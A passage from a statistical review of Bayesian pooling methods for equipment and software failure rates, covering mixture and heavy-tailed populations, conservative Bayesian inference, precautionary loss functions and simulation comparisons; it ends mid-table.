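|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7% | 0.24 | 1.89 |
| 5% | 28% | 0.41 | 1.98 |
| 10% | 45% | 0.55 | 1.99 |
| 20% | 64% | 0.71 | 2.00 |

The mixture weight can change a unit's estimated failure rate threefold after two failures, but it has little effect after five. An analyst cannot determine the weight from the group's own records alone. If the analyst starts with a uniform distribution for the weight and finds one clear outlier among ten units, the 90% interval for the weight runs from 3% to 36%. For another unit with two failures in two years, the ends of that interval give estimated failure rates of 0.34 and 0.84. Neuenschwander and colleagues suggest that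 choosing from a short list of weights will often be enough, which seems realistic because the weight can only be judged roughly.

The outlying group's distribution is even harder to estimate. *Priors and Effective Data Size in Mixture Models*, part of the documentation for the statistical program Stan, explains that each group in a mixture is effectively estimated from only its own share of the data. With ten units and one outlier, the outlying group's share is a single unit. A maximum-likelihood fit to the tenth unit's 20 failures in ten years would give that group a rate of 2.0 a year with no spread. A second bad unit with a rate of 0.5 would then fit neither group.

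The analyst therefore has to supply this distribution too, and a very vague choice can make a moderately bad unit look ordinary, as it did with the Bayes factor earlier. In the running example, the outlying group had a mean of one failure a year. If its mean were 10 (shape 1, rate 0.1 years), two failures in two years would raise the probability of being outlying only to 10%. If its mean were 100, the probability would be 1.2% and the estimate would be 0.20, almost the same as with no outlying group.

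Gasparini and Mozgunov (2025) observe that users of a similar mixture in clinical trials typically focus on the weight, and often just set the variance of the vague part to that of a single observation. The figures above suggest that the spread of the vague part deserves as much attention as the weight. An analyst could start by checking records of units that went bad elsewhere to see what failure rates they reached.

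Mixtures also have a problem called *label switching*. If the model doesn't specify which group is the ordinary one, exchanging the two groups' parameters and replacing w by 1 − w leaves the probability of the data unchanged. A simulation can then switch between the two labellings, and an average over the run may give every unit a 50% chance of being in group 1. This doesn't affect the estimates of the units' rates, which don't depend on the labels. But it makes the probability of being outlying, which is often what the analyst wanted, meaningless. Requiring the outlying group to have the higher mean fixes the labels, and so does setting its parameters in advance.

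### Populations of free shape

An analyst can estimate the shape of the whole population distribution from the records instead of choosing an outlying group. The two-stage model that Bunea and colleagues compared with Vaurio's method divides the possible failure rates into k ranges, called cells. The density is constant within each cell, and the cell probabilities are unknown. Their prior is uniform over all combinations that add up to one, which is a special case of the *Dirichlet distribution*.

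The model's parameters are easy to interpret. If there were k cells and the analyst knew that n_j of n other plants were in cell j, the next plant would belong to cell j with probability (1 + n_j)/(k + n). The model can also be solved exactly without numerical integration, although ten other plants and four cells require a sum of about a million terms.

In the formula, the number of cells still implicitly sets an outlier weight. With four cells and nine plants all in the lowest, a tenth plant has a 3/13, or 23%, chance of being in a higher one. With eight cells, the chance is 7/17, or 41%. Bunea and colleagues suggest no more than about four cells for 10 to 15 plants, with boundaries set so that the analyst expects the same number of plants in each. The worst quarter of plants would then share the top cell, and the flat density inside it would determine how plausible a very bad plant was.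 The model gives zero probability to rates above the top boundary. Bunea and colleagues acknowledge that their preliminary results were sensitive to the choice of cells and that the method needed more testing.

A *Dirichlet process* groups units into clusters that share a failure rate, without predefined cells, and the data influence how many clusters there are. Given n earlier units, the next one joins an existing cluster with probability n/(α + n), divided among the clusters in proportion to their size, or starts a new one with probability α/(α + n). The analyst chooses α and the base distribution from which each new cluster's rate is drawn. With α = 1, the tenth unit has a 10% chance of starting a new cluster and the hundredth a 1% chance.

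That decline has the same effect as the hyperprior in a large group: the longer the run of good units, the less likely the model is to assign a unit to a new kind. *Contaminated Gibbs-type priors* (Camerlenghi, Corradin and Ongaro, 2021) modifies a wide family of such models by mixing in a diffuse distribution with its own weight. The next unit then has at least that probability of having a rate shared with no other unit, however many ordinary units came before it. This diffuse component closely resembles the contamination that the T-Book model dropped.

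*Nonparametric empirical Bayes* methods estimate a free-shape population directly from the counts, without a hyperprior. Robbins found that if all units have the same exposure T, the best estimate for a unit with x failures depends on the population only through the probabilities of the counts:

estimate = (x + 1) P(x + 1) / (T P(x))

An analyst can replace these probabilities with the observed proportions of units with x + 1 and x failures. This may work for thousands of insurance policies, but it fails badly for ten pumps. In the group of ten, no unit had two or 21 failures, so the formula gives an estimate of zero for all ten, including the one with 20 failures.

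Maximum likelihood over all possible populations is better behaved. For those ten units, the best-fitting population has a 90% chance of a rate of 0.1 a year and a 10% chance of a rate of 2.0. The analyst can identify the outlying unit without specifying an outlier weight or an outlying distribution, and the other nine estimates stay at 0.1. But the fitted population allows only those two rates. An eleventh unit with two failures in two years would have an almost exactly even chance of having either rate, so its estimate would be 1.05, although its own record is reasonably consistent with any rate from about 0.2 to 3.

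## Limits on pooling when a unit's own record is short

Heavy-tailed and mixture populations improve the estimate for an outlying unit only once it has had a surprising number of failures. Until a bad unit fails, its record looks like a good unit's. A unit with a true rate of one failure a year has a 37% chance (e^(−1)) of having no failures in its first year.

If the unit has no failures in one year, the pooled estimate under the running example's gamma population (a = 2, b = 20 years) is (2 + 0)/(20 + 1), or 0.095 failures a year. This is less than a tenth of the unit's true rate and slightly below the population mean of 0.1.

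Now add the outlying group from the mixture example, with shape 1 and rate 1 year. The probability of a clean year is (20/21)², or 0.907, for an ordinary unit and 1/2 for an outlying one. The clean year therefore multiplies the odds that the unit is outlying by 0.5/0.907, or 0.55, whatever those odds were. An outlier weight of 5% falls to 2.8%, and a weight of 50% falls to 36%. The estimate within the outlying group is (1 + 0)/(1 + 1), or 0.5, so the averages are

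0.972 × 0.095 + 0.028 × 0.5 = 0.107

0.645 × 0.095 + 0.355 × 0.5 = 0.24

Without any pooling, the Jeffreys prior gives (0 + ½)/1, or 0.5.

| Assumption | Estimate before the first year | Estimate after a clean first year |
|---|---|---|
| Gamma population | 0.10 | 0.095 |
| Mixture, 5% outlier weight | 0.145 | 0.107 |
| Mixture, 50% outlier weight | 0.55 | 0.24 |
| Own record with Jeffreys prior | undefined | 0.5 |

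The record is the same in every row, yet the final estimates differ fivefold. The first three estimates are in the same order as before the year began, because one clean year is too little evidence to override the analyst's chosen weight. A heavier tail doesn't help either, since the log-Cauchy population gave a clean record a slightly lower estimate than the gamma did. An outlier test can't flag a unit that has had no failures.

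### Leaving the unit out of the pool

The analyst can choose not to pool this unit and accept a wide interval. With the Jeffreys prior, the 90% interval after one year without failures is 0.002 to 1.9 failures a year. This interval contains the true rate of 1.0, whereas the narrower interval from the gamma population, 0.017 to 0.23, does not.

Even this estimate depends on a prior. A uniform prior over all rates would give 1.0 instead of 0.5, and the estimate from the unit's own record without a prior is zero. When the record contains no failures, the interval is more informative than any of these three estimates.

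If the excluded unit is in fact ordinary, the estimate of 0.5 is about five times too high, and the unit needs about eight years without a failure before the upper end of its interval drops to 0.24, where an ordinary unit in the pool starts. For very reliable equipment, the wait can be impractical. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) gives the standard figure for a system that acts on demand, which must handle 4,602 representative demands without failure to support 99% confidence that it fails on fewer than one in 1,000.

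A clean record can't show that a unit is outlying, so the reason for leaving it out of the pool must come from elsewhere, such as a new design or an unfamiliar operating environment. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, argue that experience with earlier systems must be entirely appropriate to the new one before an analyst may pool it, and that this is often hard to demonstrate for software. For example, a control system may have run for years in another industry under demands that differ in ways that affect its reliability. They also doubt that an analyst can realistically describe her beliefs about every possible relationship between several systems' reliabilities, as the hyperprior of a two-stage model requires.

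### Capping the shrinkage

A less drastic option is to keep the unit in the pool but limit how far pooling can move its estimate. This is the "limited translation" rule that Efron and Morris proposed. Let X be a unit's own measurement, σ its standard error and P the pooled estimate. The analyst chooses a cap of D standard errors, and then

- if X is above the group mean, the estimate is the larger of P and X − Dσ
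- if X is below the group mean, the estimate is the smaller of P and X + Dσ

Most units lie close enough to the group that the cap doesn't affect them, so they keep the full benefit of pooling. For a unit far from the group, the estimate is its own measurement moved D standard errors toward the group. When σ is 1, the expected squared error of that estimate is 1 + D², compared with 1 for the measurement alone.

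Efron and Morris used data for 18 baseball players to try a cap of 0.68 standard errors. It lowered the largest possible expected squared error for a single player from 4.60 to 1.52 and kept 80% of the reduction in total error from Stein's rule. According to *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator*, a textbook chapter that uses the same data, a looser cap of one standard error loses only about 10% of that reduction. This cap moves the prediction for Clemente from .294 to .334, much closer to the .346 he went on to hit.

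These guarantees apply to expected error, so the cap can still make an individual estimate worse. Munson's poor start was mostly bad luck, and the cap of 0.68 standard errors kept his estimate near that record, which increased his error from 1.08 to 1.49 on the transformed scale.

The same weakness matters for a bad unit that has been lucky. One way to apply a cap to a failure count x is to work with 2√x, which has a standard error of roughly 1 (the approximation is poor for very small counts). For the unit with two failures in two years, 2√2 is 2.83. A cap of one standard error stops the estimate at 1.83 on this scale, or 0.42 failures a year, compared with 0.18 from the gamma population alone. For the unit with one clean year, pooling raises the estimate from the own-record value of zero to 0.095. This is a move of about 0.6 standard errors, so the cap has no effect. A tighter cap would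 only push the estimate back towards zero.

An analyst worried about safety could reasonably apply the cap only to units with worse-than-average records. This keeps pooling from hiding failures that have happened, without giving extra credit for a short clean record.

### The worst case over every prior that fits

In the clean-year example, the analyst had to supply a whole population distribution, including the far tail, about which she knew almost nothing. *Conservative Bayesian inference* requires only the beliefs she can defend, such as "I am 95% sure that the rate is below 0.24". She considers every prior distribution consistent with those beliefs, updates each one on the unit's record, and reports the most pessimistic result.

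The method grew partly out of the licensing of Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor, in the early 1990s. The software in its main protection system was originally required to fail on no more than one demand in 10,000. Experts could not agree that the evidence supported this, and a review of the plant's safety case found that one in 1,000 would be enough. As Bishop and colleagues recall, part of the reasoning seemed to be that people who are fairly confident of the stronger figure can treat the weaker one as certain.

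Bishop and colleagues asked when such a step is justified. Suppose an expert is 99% sure that a system's failure probability is below one in 100,000. The worst prior consistent with this belief puts 99% of the probability at exactly one in 100,000 and the other 1% on a system that fails every time. The expected failure probability is then 0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.01 × 1, or just over 0.01. This is ten times worse than one in 1,000, and nearly all of it comes from the 1% of doubt. They call the conservatism "very unforgiving" until the expert can add evidence of extensive failure-free operation.

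Failure-free operation helps because it makes the most extreme possibilities less believable. Take the running example again, with an analyst who says only that she is 95% sure the rate is no higher than 0.24 a year, roughly the 95th percentile of the gamma population. The worst prior puts 95% of the probability at 0.24 and the remaining 5% at some higher rate z. If z is very high, a clean year almost rules it out. If z is only slightly above 0.24, it hardly affects the average. After T clean years, the most damaging choice is

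z = S + 1/T

where S is the resulting worst-case estimate. For one clean year, solving this together with Bayes' theorem gives z = 1.26 and S = 0.26. The gamma population, which satisfies the same stated belief, gave 0.095. The difference comes from everything else that the gamma formula assumes.

More clean years barely improve the worst case. After ten clean years it is still 0.24, compared with 0.067 from the gamma, because the analyst never said that the rate might be well below 0.24. If she also says that the rate is equally likely to be above or below 0.084, the gamma's median, the worst case after one clean year falls to 0.17. If she is instead only 50% sure that the rate is below 0.24, it rises to 0.52. So the method removes the assumption about the shape of the tail, but the result still depends heavily on the probability the analyst assigns to the tail.

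### How the worst case is found

The set of possible priors is infinite, so an analyst can't check them one at a time. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, solve the problem for software that has handled k demands correctly and failed on r. The quantity of interest is the probability that it will handle the next m demands without failure. If X is its unknown probability of failing on a demand, the analyst has to find the prior that minimises

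E[X^r (1 − X)^(k+m)] / E[X^r (1 − X)^k]

The denominator is the probability of the record so far, and the numerator is the probability of that record followed by m successes. The analyst expresses her beliefs as constraints by dividing the range from 0 to 1 into intervals and stating the probability that X lies in each.

The first step is to show that, for any prior, a prior with just one possible value in each interval gives the same ratio. This reduces a search over all distributions to a choice of one point per interval. When there have been no failures, the worst points follow a simple pattern:

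- In the lower intervals, the point is at the top end, so that a good system is as bad as the stated beliefs allow.
- In the higher intervals, it is at the bottom end, because a worse system would probably have failed already.
- In one interval between them, it is at a value y that balances the two effects. If the worst-case probability is φ, then y satisfies φ = (1 − y)^m (m + k)/k.

Each of the last two quantities depends on the other, so the analyst starts with a guess and recalculates until the two are consistent. The calculation converged quickly in the cases that Salako and Muhammad checked.

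The paper's main example starts from a uniform prior on X. Under that prior, software needs 4,602 demands without failure to support a 99% probability of handling the next 46. A second calculation keeps only three probabilities from the uniform prior: that X is below one in a million, between one in a million and one in 10,000, and above one in 10,000. The worst case over all priors that agree with these probabilities requires 46,861 failure-free demands, about ten times as many. Both calculations assume a failure-free record and use the same three probabilities, so the extra 42,000 demands are needed because the second doesn't assume that belief is spread evenly within each interval.

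If the analyst has stated probabilities for only two intervals, a single failure reduces the worst-case probability of future success to zero, however many demands the software has handled correctly. Salako and Muhammad defend this result as correctly showing that the stated beliefs are too weak to rule out a hopeless system. Their logic seems right, but a regulator who gets an answer of zero will still need more evidence or another method.

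The worst prior also depends on the question, so an analyst can't reuse one "safe" prior for every question. The prior that gives the highest expected failure probability does not generally give the lowest confidence that the failure probability is below some limit. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), a study of self-driving cars, warns that using the worst prior for one question to answer another always makes the answer too optimistic.

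The method also does not protect against errors in the record or the failure model. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a safety monitor in a self-driving car that can fail by raising a false alarm or missing a real danger. If the log shows that the monitor failed but not how, even an attempt to use the data conservatively can lead to a dangerously optimistic conclusion.

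### A replacement believed to be no worse

In practice, pooling often takes a simple form: an operator replaces an old system and argues that the new one is at least as good. Researchers at City, University of London studied how strong this argument is. In one example, an assessor is 99% sure that the old system fails on no more than one demand in 1,000, and 90% sure that the new system is no worse.

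Both beliefs could be wrong, and in the worst case they are never wrong together. At least 89% of the probability must then go to a good old system with an equally good or better replacement. The other 11% can go to a replacement that always fails. Before any tests, the worst-case failure probability of the new system is therefore

0.89 × 0.001 + 0.11 × 1 = 0.111

After 1,000 tests without failure, the worst case is 0.00104. Tests quickly remove the most extreme doubt, but no number of tests can bring the worst case below 0.001, because the assessor has said nothing to suggest that either system is better than that.

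Littlewood and colleagues examine only one way past this floor when so little else is known about the old system, which is to have some confidence that it has no faults at all. If the assessor gives this a probability of 50%, 10,000 failure-free tests bring the worst case down to 0.000037. Software could conceivably be faultless because it doesn't wear out, but the same argument would not work for a pump, which does.

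They also found that using the old system's distribution of failure probabilities as the prior for the new one gives optimistic estimates once testing starts, even when the assessor is certain that the new system is no worse. The prior seems cautious because the new system's true failure probability can only be the same or lower. In one case, the old system's distribution has a mean of about 0.001. After 100,000 tests without a failure, this prior gives an estimate of about 9 failures per million demands, but the worst case is 26 per million.

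This is because the new system might improve on the old one only where the old one would have been terrible. Under the shortcut, a terrible system would fail its tests, so passing them is strong evidence that the system is good. But if the new system is just good enough to pass, passing is weaker evidence, so a real but modest improvement can make a clean record less reassuring.

### When a missed unit costs more than a false alarm

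The estimates so far have mostly been averages, such as 0.107 failures a year, which are best under squared error. Squared error penalizes overestimates and underestimates equally, but an unnecessary inspection might take a few days of work, while missing a failure-prone unit could lead to an accident.

Norstrøm (1996), in *The Use of Precautionary Loss Functions in Risk Analysis*, proposes a cost that grows without limit as the estimate approaches zero. In its simplest form, the cost is the squared error divided by the estimate, so an estimate of half the true rate costs as much as an estimate of twice the true rate. The best estimate for a gamma distribution is then its mean multiplied by

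√(1 + 1/shape)

For an offshore pump with a posterior shape of 1.31, this correction raises the estimate by 33%, from 51.7 to 68.7 failures per million hours. The correction gets smaller as failures accumulate. After the clean first year in the running example, it raises the gamma estimate only from 0.095 to 0.117, but it raises the 5% mixture estimate from 0.107 to 0.165, because the mixture gives high rates more probability.

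If the choice is simply whether to act, the analyst needs the probability that the unit is unacceptable. Austin (2008), in *Bayes rules for optimally using Bayesian hierarchical regression models in provider profiling*, works this out for hospitals. Suppose that missing a bad hospital costs k times as much as wrongly flagging a good one. The expected cost is lowest if the analyst flags a hospital whenever

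P(rate above the acceptable limit | data) > 1/(1 + k)

This is the same as comparing an upper percentile with the limit. If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the analyst uses the median. If a miss is 19 times as bad, she uses the 95th percentile, and if it is 99 times as bad, she uses the 99th.

Austin applied the rule to deaths after heart attacks at 163 hospitals in Ontario, counting a hospital as bad if the odds of death were more than 50% above average. The rule flagged one hospital when the penalty for a false alarm was twice that for a miss, three when the penalties were equal, and eight when the penalty for a miss was twice that for a false alarm. When the penalties also grew with the size of the error, the eight fell to four or five. The relative size of the penalties affected the results more than their mathematical form did, and Austin argues that doctors, patients and administrators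 should openly debate what the relative size should be.

*Regulator Loss Functions and Hierarchical Modeling for Safety Decision Making* applies a similar approach to medical devices and assigns a separate loss to each action the regulator can take.

In the running example, let a rate above 0.5 failures a year be unacceptable. After one clean year:

| Assumption | Mean | 95th percentile | 99th percentile | Probability of a rate above 0.5 |
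|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamma population | 0.095 | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.03% |
| Mixture, 5% outlier weight | 0.107 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 1.1% |
| Mixture, 50% outlier weight | 0.24 | 0.98 | 1.8 | 13% |
| Own record with Jeffreys prior | 0.5 | 1.9 | 3.3 | 32% |

The first two rows have almost the same mean and 95th percentile. With a 5% outlier weight, the unit's probability of being outlying has dropped to 2.8%, so the outlying group lies mostly beyond the 95th percentile and shows up clearly only at the 99th. An analyst who always reports a 95% limit would miss it. The choice of percentile should depend on the costs of a miss and a false alarm. Under this mixture, an inspection is worthwhile if a miss costs more than about 93 times as much as a false alarm.

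Under the gamma population, the same inspection would be worthwhile only if a miss cost more than about 3,200 times as much. An upper percentile reflects only the uncertainty already in the population distribution, and the gamma gives almost no probability to a unit this bad. The analyst therefore has to settle the outlier weight, or the beliefs she is willing to state, before choosing a percentile can help much.

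## Comparisons on simulated and constructed failure data

The methods described so far can give very different estimates from the same record, and nobody knows a real plant's true failure rate well enough to say which is closest. In a simulation, the researcher chooses the true rates, generates failure counts from them and measures each method's error. A simpler test applies each method to a few constructed records, one of which is out of line with the rest, and shows how the method treats that outlier.

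### Long-tailed groups of 15 and 45 units

Gaver and O'Muircheartaigh simulated 200 groups of 15 units for each setting. Each unit's log rate was μ + τz exp(hz²), where z is a standard normal draw. They set h to 0.15, which stretches both tails. The resulting population is neither lognormal nor log-Student, so neither method they compared had the advantage of assuming exactly the right shape.

"Restricted shrinkage" is their log-Student method with four degrees of freedom, which weakens the pull on units far from the centre. "Simple shrinkage" leaves out that weakening and is close to assuming a lognormal population. They recorded the average squared error for the units with the smallest, middle and largest true rates in each group. Gaver had reported the same simulation a year earlier, along with 100 runs on groups of 45 units with a slightly shorter tail:

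| Group | Method | Smallest rate | Middle rate | Largest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 units, typical rate 0.37 | No pooling | 0.007 | 0.030 | 0.32 |
| | Simple shrinkage | 0.019 | 0.020 | 0.35 |
| | Restricted shrinkage | 0.016 | 0.019 | 0.33 |
| 15 units, typical rate 0.14 | No pooling | 0.0026 | 0.014 | 0.27 |
| | Simple shrinkage | 0.0054 | 0.0057 | 0.30 |
| | Restricted shrinkage | 0.0050 | 0.0060 | 0.28 |
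| 45 units | No pooling | 0.011 | 0.13 | 2.61 |
| | Simple shrinkage | 0.044 | 0.069 | 2.71 |
| | Restricted shrinkage | 0.030 | 0.067 | 2.65 |

(The 1986 paper prints 0.050 where the table has 0.0050. The earlier report has the smaller figure, which fits its neighbours.)

Either kind of pooling cut the error for the middle unit by a third to three fifths. For the largest rate, simple shrinkage increased the error by only 4% to 11% compared with no pooling, and restricted shrinkage removed roughly two thirds of that increase. Gaver and O'Muircheartaigh call the results "suggestive if not dramatic".

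The length of the records explains much of this. Without pooling, the expected squared error of a unit's estimate is its true rate divided by its exposure. Each of the 45 units had an exposure of 5, so an error of 2.61 implies that the largest true rate averaged about 13, which would produce about 65 failures. An estimate based on 65 failures hardly needs protection from being pulled toward the rest of the population. The middle unit had about three failures on average, and the unit with the lowest rate usually had none. Estimating that unit's rate as zero adds very little squared error, which is why no pooling does so well in that column.

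The comparison is also somewhat unfair to pooling, because it selects units by their true rates. A real analyst sees only the units' records, and the worst record often reflects both a high rate and bad luck. Pooling corrects for the bad luck, but the comparison shows little of this benefit because it always uses the unit with the highest true rate.

Neither report simulated a gamma population. Gaver and O'Muircheartaigh thought that using one might be "relatively harmless", mainly because it had not shrunk the largest rates too much in their real data. *Regression analysis of hierarchical poisson-like event rate data* (Gaver, Jacobs and O'Muircheartaigh, 1990) followed this up with simulations of predicted failure rates. The results "tentatively suggest" that a model with a gamma population can adapt well to log-Student data, particularly if the log-Student model's extra computation is a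 burden. That burden had largely gone by 2010, when Kelly and colleagues no longer considered numerical calculation a limitation because open-source software could do it.

A fitted gamma can adapt because it widens to take in the extreme units, as it did for the group of ten.

### A pump with too many failures

The gamma cannot adapt when the analyst fixes the population in advance. Kelly and colleagues compared several priors fixed in this way for a pump with an expected failure probability of 0.001, updating each with data from 50 demands.

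They started with the *constrained noninformative prior*, the most commonly used prior of its type in nuclear risk assessment. The analyst specifies only a mean, and the prior otherwise stays as close as possible to the Jeffreys prior. For this pump it is approximately a beta distribution with parameters 0.498 and 498. Despite its name, it carries a lot of information, equivalent to having already observed half a failure in about 500 demands.

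The logistic-normal prior assumes that the log-odds of failure are normally distributed, here with mean −7.7 and standard deviation 1.3. Kelly and colleagues chose these values to match the mean and 95th percentile of the constrained prior. The mixture and the logistic-Cauchy prior are the ones described earlier. With the published parameters, the estimated failure probabilities are:

| Failures in 50 demands | Constrained noninformative | Mixture | Logistic-normal | Logistic-Cauchy | Jeffreys |
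|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0027 | 0.0031 | 0.0034 | 0.013 | 0.029 |
| 2 | 0.0046 | 0.0074 | 0.0093 | 0.033 | 0.049 |
| 3 | 0.0064 | 0.015 | 0.019 | 0.053 | 0.069 |
| 5 | 0.010 | 0.031 | 0.047 | 0.094 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 0.019 | 0.058 | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| 25 | 0.046 | 0.13 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

If the pump fails on half of its demands, the constrained prior still gives an estimate of about 0.05, a tenth of the Jeffreys estimate. The estimate stays low because the prior has a light tail, with only a 0.1% chance that the failure probability is above about 0.01. The threshold for the same 0.1% chance is about 0.03 under the logistic-normal prior and practically 1 under the logistic-Cauchy.

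Each additional failure adds 0.02 to the failure rate calculated from the pump's own record alone. The logistic-Cauchy estimate rises by the same amount from the second failure onwards, which shows that the data then outweigh the prior. Kelly and colleagues place this change after the third failure for the logistic-normal prior, but it is gradual. After five failures, the logistic-normal estimate is still less than half the pump's recorded rate of 0.10, and after ten it is about two thirds of the recorded 0.20.

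The mixture estimate moves toward the degraded group rather than toward the pump's own data. After about five failures, each further failure adds only 0.005 to the estimate, because the degraded group carries as much weight as 150 observed demands. A mixture therefore needs a degraded group wide enough to include the worst pumps the analyst might meet.

This comparison shows how strongly failures affect the estimate under each prior, but not which estimate is most accurate, because the example has no true failure probability. If the pump came from the constrained prior's population, about three in a thousand such pumps would fail two or more times in 50 demands. Pumps with exactly two failures would have an average failure probability of 0.0046, and the logistic-Cauchy estimate would be seven times too high. The rows for two and three failures matter more than the 25-failure case, since an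 operator would presumably repair a pump long before it failed 25 times. In those two rows, the estimates differ by factors of seven and eight even when the Jeffreys prior is excluded.

### One plant against five

In the cases Bunea and colleagues constructed, which came up earlier in the dispute over double counting, either one plant has five failures and five others have none, or one has none and five others have five each. They ran both cases at 10,000 and 1,000 hours of exposure. The table gives rates per 100,000 hours, and its last column adds results from the moment matching used earlier for the group of ten.

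| Plant of interest | Own record | Vaurio's method | Two-stage Dirichlet model | Moment matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 failures in 10,000 hours, others none | 50 | 49 | 50 | 42 |
| No failures in 10,000 hours, others 5 each | 0 | 5.8 | 13 | 42 |
| 5 failures in 1,000 hours, others none | 500 | 487 | 561 | 417 |
| No failures in 1,000 hours, others 5 each | 0 | 58 | 141 | 417 |

All three methods keep the high plant's estimate fairly close to its own record, but they disagree widely about the low plant, mostly because five failures constrain a rate more than zero failures do. If the high plant had the same rate as the five clean ones, the chance of five or more failures would be about 3 in 100,000. If the low plant had the same rate as the five others, it would still have about a 1% chance of no failures. The likelihood alone rules out a low rate for the high plant, but the low plant's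 clean record is compatible with a wide range of rates, so its estimate depends on the choice of population.

Vaurio's method also shrinks the low plant's estimate more than the high plant's. The six counts are equally spread out in both cases, but their mean is five times as high when five of the plants have failed, which gives a larger b and so stronger shrinkage. The published estimates imply a weight of 97% on the high plant's own record and 86% on the low plant's.

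Moment matching goes further and pools the low plant completely. The sample variance of the counts 0, 5, 5, 5, 5 and 5 exactly equals the variance expected by chance if all six plants had the same rate, so the method estimates no variation between their rates. With these counts, the plant with no failures is not clearly an outlier. Vaurio's method avoids complete pooling by shifting its variance estimate upwards, which keeps the estimate positive as long as any plant has had a failure.

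The Dirichlet results depend on where the paper put the boundaries of its cells. The 1,000-hour cases have the same failure counts in a tenth of the time, so every estimate should be ten times as high. Vaurio's estimates are, apart from rounding, but the Dirichlet estimates are 11 times as high, and the high plant's estimate exceeds its observed failure rate. This is because the paper raised the top boundary tenfold, from 100 to 1,000 failures per 100,000 hours, but left the lower boundaries unchanged.

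In another test, four plants had rates between 5 and 25 failures per 1,000 hours, and a fifth had no failures. After 100 failure-free hours, the Dirichlet model put the fifth plant's rate at 4.8 per 1,000 hours. Without the other plants' records, it would have been 4.1. After 1,000 failure-free hours the two figures were 1.16 and 1.10, and after 10,000 both were 0.12. Even at 100 hours, the other plants' records raised the estimate by less than 20%, and the preset cells had much more influence.

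### Two hundred counts with known outliers

Hamura and colleagues ran a larger simulation, with 200 units and exposures between 1 and 5. Ordinary units had rates averaging 1, and each unit had a 5% or 10% chance of being an outlier with a much higher rate. They tried four combinations of distributions for the ordinary and outlying rates, ran each 1,000 times, and reported errors separately for ordinary and outlying units.

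The gamma model did worst in the scenario where half of the ordinary units had a rate of exactly 1 and the other half followed a gamma distribution:

| Method | Squared error, ordinary units (5% outliers) | Squared error, outliers (5%) | Outliers inside their 95% interval (5%) | Squared error, outliers (10%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pooling | 0.40 | 2.94 | not reported | 2.82 |
| Gamma population | 0.21 | 5.02 | 70% | 3.25 |
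| Inverse-gamma local scales | 0.19 | 3.79 | 85% | 3.09 |
| Extremely heavy-tailed prior | 0.26 | 3.03 | 91% | 2.78 |
| Nonparametric empirical Bayes | 0.18 | 3.17 | not reported | 2.54 |

With 5% outliers, the gamma model nearly halved the error for ordinary units and raised it by 70% for outlying ones. Its average error over all 200 units was still lower than with no pooling, at 0.45 compared with 0.53. The extremely heavy-tailed prior almost eliminated the increase in error for outlying units, but its error for ordinary units was somewhat larger than the gamma model's. An older heavy-tailed prior, the Gauss hypergeometric, did slightly better on the outlying units, with an error of 2.90, but its error for ordinary units was 0.43, so it kept none of the benefit of pooling for them.

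Doubling the share of outliers improved the gamma model's estimates for them, because more extreme counts widened the fitted population. The model is therefore most misleading when outliers are rare. When all the ordinary rates came from a gamma distribution, the ordinary group was more spread out and the model's error for outliers was also lower, at 3.86 with 5% outliers.

When there were about 20 outliers, the nonparametric method did better on them than any other method, including no pooling. There were enough of them to estimate what outlying units were like and to pool them with one another. This result probably doesn't carry over to a group of ten plants with one bad member, because that plant has no other outliers to be pooled with.

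These outliers also had long records. The printed design gives them an average failure rate of 5 in the first three scenarios, but the errors of the estimates made without pooling imply an average of about 7. At an average exposure of 3, a rate of 7 gives about 20 failures per outlying unit.

Pia and Vanhatalo studied the other kind of harm, in which an outlier distorts what a model infers from the rest of the data. They generated 10 or 100 regular counts from a Poisson regression with one explanatory variable, then added an outlier and moved it further from the others in ten steps. The outlying count was sometimes too high and sometimes too low, and the error was in either the count or the explanatory variable. They measured the distortion by comparing the posterior distributions of the regression coefficients with and without the outlier, and repeated the procedure 20 times.

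Every type of outlier badly distorted the plain Poisson model. The gamma version was reasonably robust to counts that were too low, but not to counts that were too high. The log-Student and rescaled-beta versions were robust to outlying counts in both directions, and the log-Student usually rejected them more completely. Both were much less sensitive than the other two to moderate errors in the explanatory variable, although neither rejects extreme errors.

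The heavier tail was not always better. Pia and Vanhatalo also checked how often the models' 80% intervals contained the true coefficients. With 10 regular counts and one outlier, the rescaled beta had almost full coverage. They count this as the best result, though an 80% interval with coverage that high is wider than it needs to be. With 100 regular counts, the log-Student did best and the gamma came second, while the rescaled beta's coverage dropped sharply.

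The gamma model was at a disadvantage in this test because Pia and Vanhatalo fixed its shape at ½. That value assumes large differences between units, but their regular counts varied only by chance around the regression line. An analyst pooling plant records would normally estimate the shape. The counts were also far larger than most failure counts. The expected count reached about 150 at the upper end of the regression line, and the too-high outliers were up to three times the largest regular count.

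### How the size of the outlier affects the ranking

In all the simulations, pooling made estimates for ordinary units much more accurate, and estimates for a high outlier were less accurate with a light-tailed population than with a heavy-tailed one, though the size of that difference varied. Simple shrinkage raised the largest unit's squared error by about a tenth at most in Gaver's simulations, while the gamma model raised the outliers' error by 70% in one of Hamura and colleagues' scenarios. In Kelly and colleagues' example, the constrained prior gave an estimate one-tenth of the rate calculated from the pump's own record.

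Two features of the designs explain most of these differences. Gaver's and Hamura's groups fitted the population distribution to data that included the outliers, so it could widen, whereas Kelly and colleagues fixed theirs in advance. The designs also differed in how much data the outlier had relative to the imaginary data that the population distribution represented. Gaver's largest units had dozens of failures, enough to outweigh any fitted population, but 50 demands have little effect on an estimate when the population is equivalent to 500 imaginary demands.

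None of these simulations gives errors for a bad unit with only a couple of failures, which is the hardest case for an analyst. The running example's populations are simple enough to calculate the errors directly. The next table gives the root-mean-square error, in failures a year, after two years of exposure. The ordinary units come from the gamma population (a = 2, b = 20 years), and the other two columns are for units with three and ten times the average rate.

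| Method | Ordinary units | Unit with a true rate of 0.3 | Unit with a true rate of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pooling | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.71 |
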